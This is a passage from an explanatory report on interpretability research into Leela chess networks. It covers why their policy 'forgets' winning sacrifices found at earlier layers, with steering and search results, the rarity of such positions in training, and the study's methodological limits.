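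Such a probability is still useful to a search. The table shows how often Leela's engine plays the solution to a forgotten puzzle with the normal policy and with the policy from layer 13. The value head is the same in both cases.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

Steering counts against a simple version of the capacity explanation, because it adds the same set of numbers for every puzzle and so can't supply a missing calculation. The policy also responds to whether the line works. In 86.3% of forgotten puzzles, the researchers found a small change to the board that worsened the position and cut the odds of the correct move by at least 63%, enough to reduce a 16% probability to under 7%, while barely affecting a weak network. The network evidently has some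 of the relevant information, though perhaps too little to justify a sacrifice.

### Rarity in training

The puzzles come from games between people, and Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in Leela's training. If they had, the search targets would have pushed the policy toward the solutions. This is compatible with the habit of safe play, because it explains why training never corrected the habit in these positions.

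Further training could help show whether the network misses these moves because it saw too few examples or because its capacity is limited. Researchers could train it on search targets for half of the forgotten puzzles, mixed with ordinary positions, and test it on the other half. If it learned to solve the held-out puzzles without sacrificing too often in ordinary positions, it had lacked examples. If it could improve only by making too many sacrifices, it probably lacks the capacity to tell the two kinds of position apart.

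### Artifacts of reading earlier layers

The network was never trained to produce a move at layer 12, so the move read from that layer may be partly an artifact of the method. The definition of a forgotten puzzle adds to this risk, because a puzzle counts if the correct move ranks first at any earlier layer. The correct move ranks first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. In the rest, it lost first place before that layer, and in some it may have held it only briefly.

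The readings are not arbitrary, though, because the policies get stronger with depth and the one from layer 13 works inside a real search. Keeping some constant terms that the method normally removes changed the success rate by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes.

However, they ran the steering and look-ahead experiments on only one network, and they don't identify the mechanism that implements the preference for safety. Their safety measures also come from Stockfish and describe only the position immediately after a move.

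The choice of puzzles is a further limit, since each has a winning move, often one that a cautious player would reject. The puzzles can show that the network tends to pass over such moves, but they are a poor test of whether this tendency hurts its play overall. A network that misses some winning sacrifices but blunders less often may serve the search's objective better across a whole game, and the puzzles measure only the missed sacrifices.
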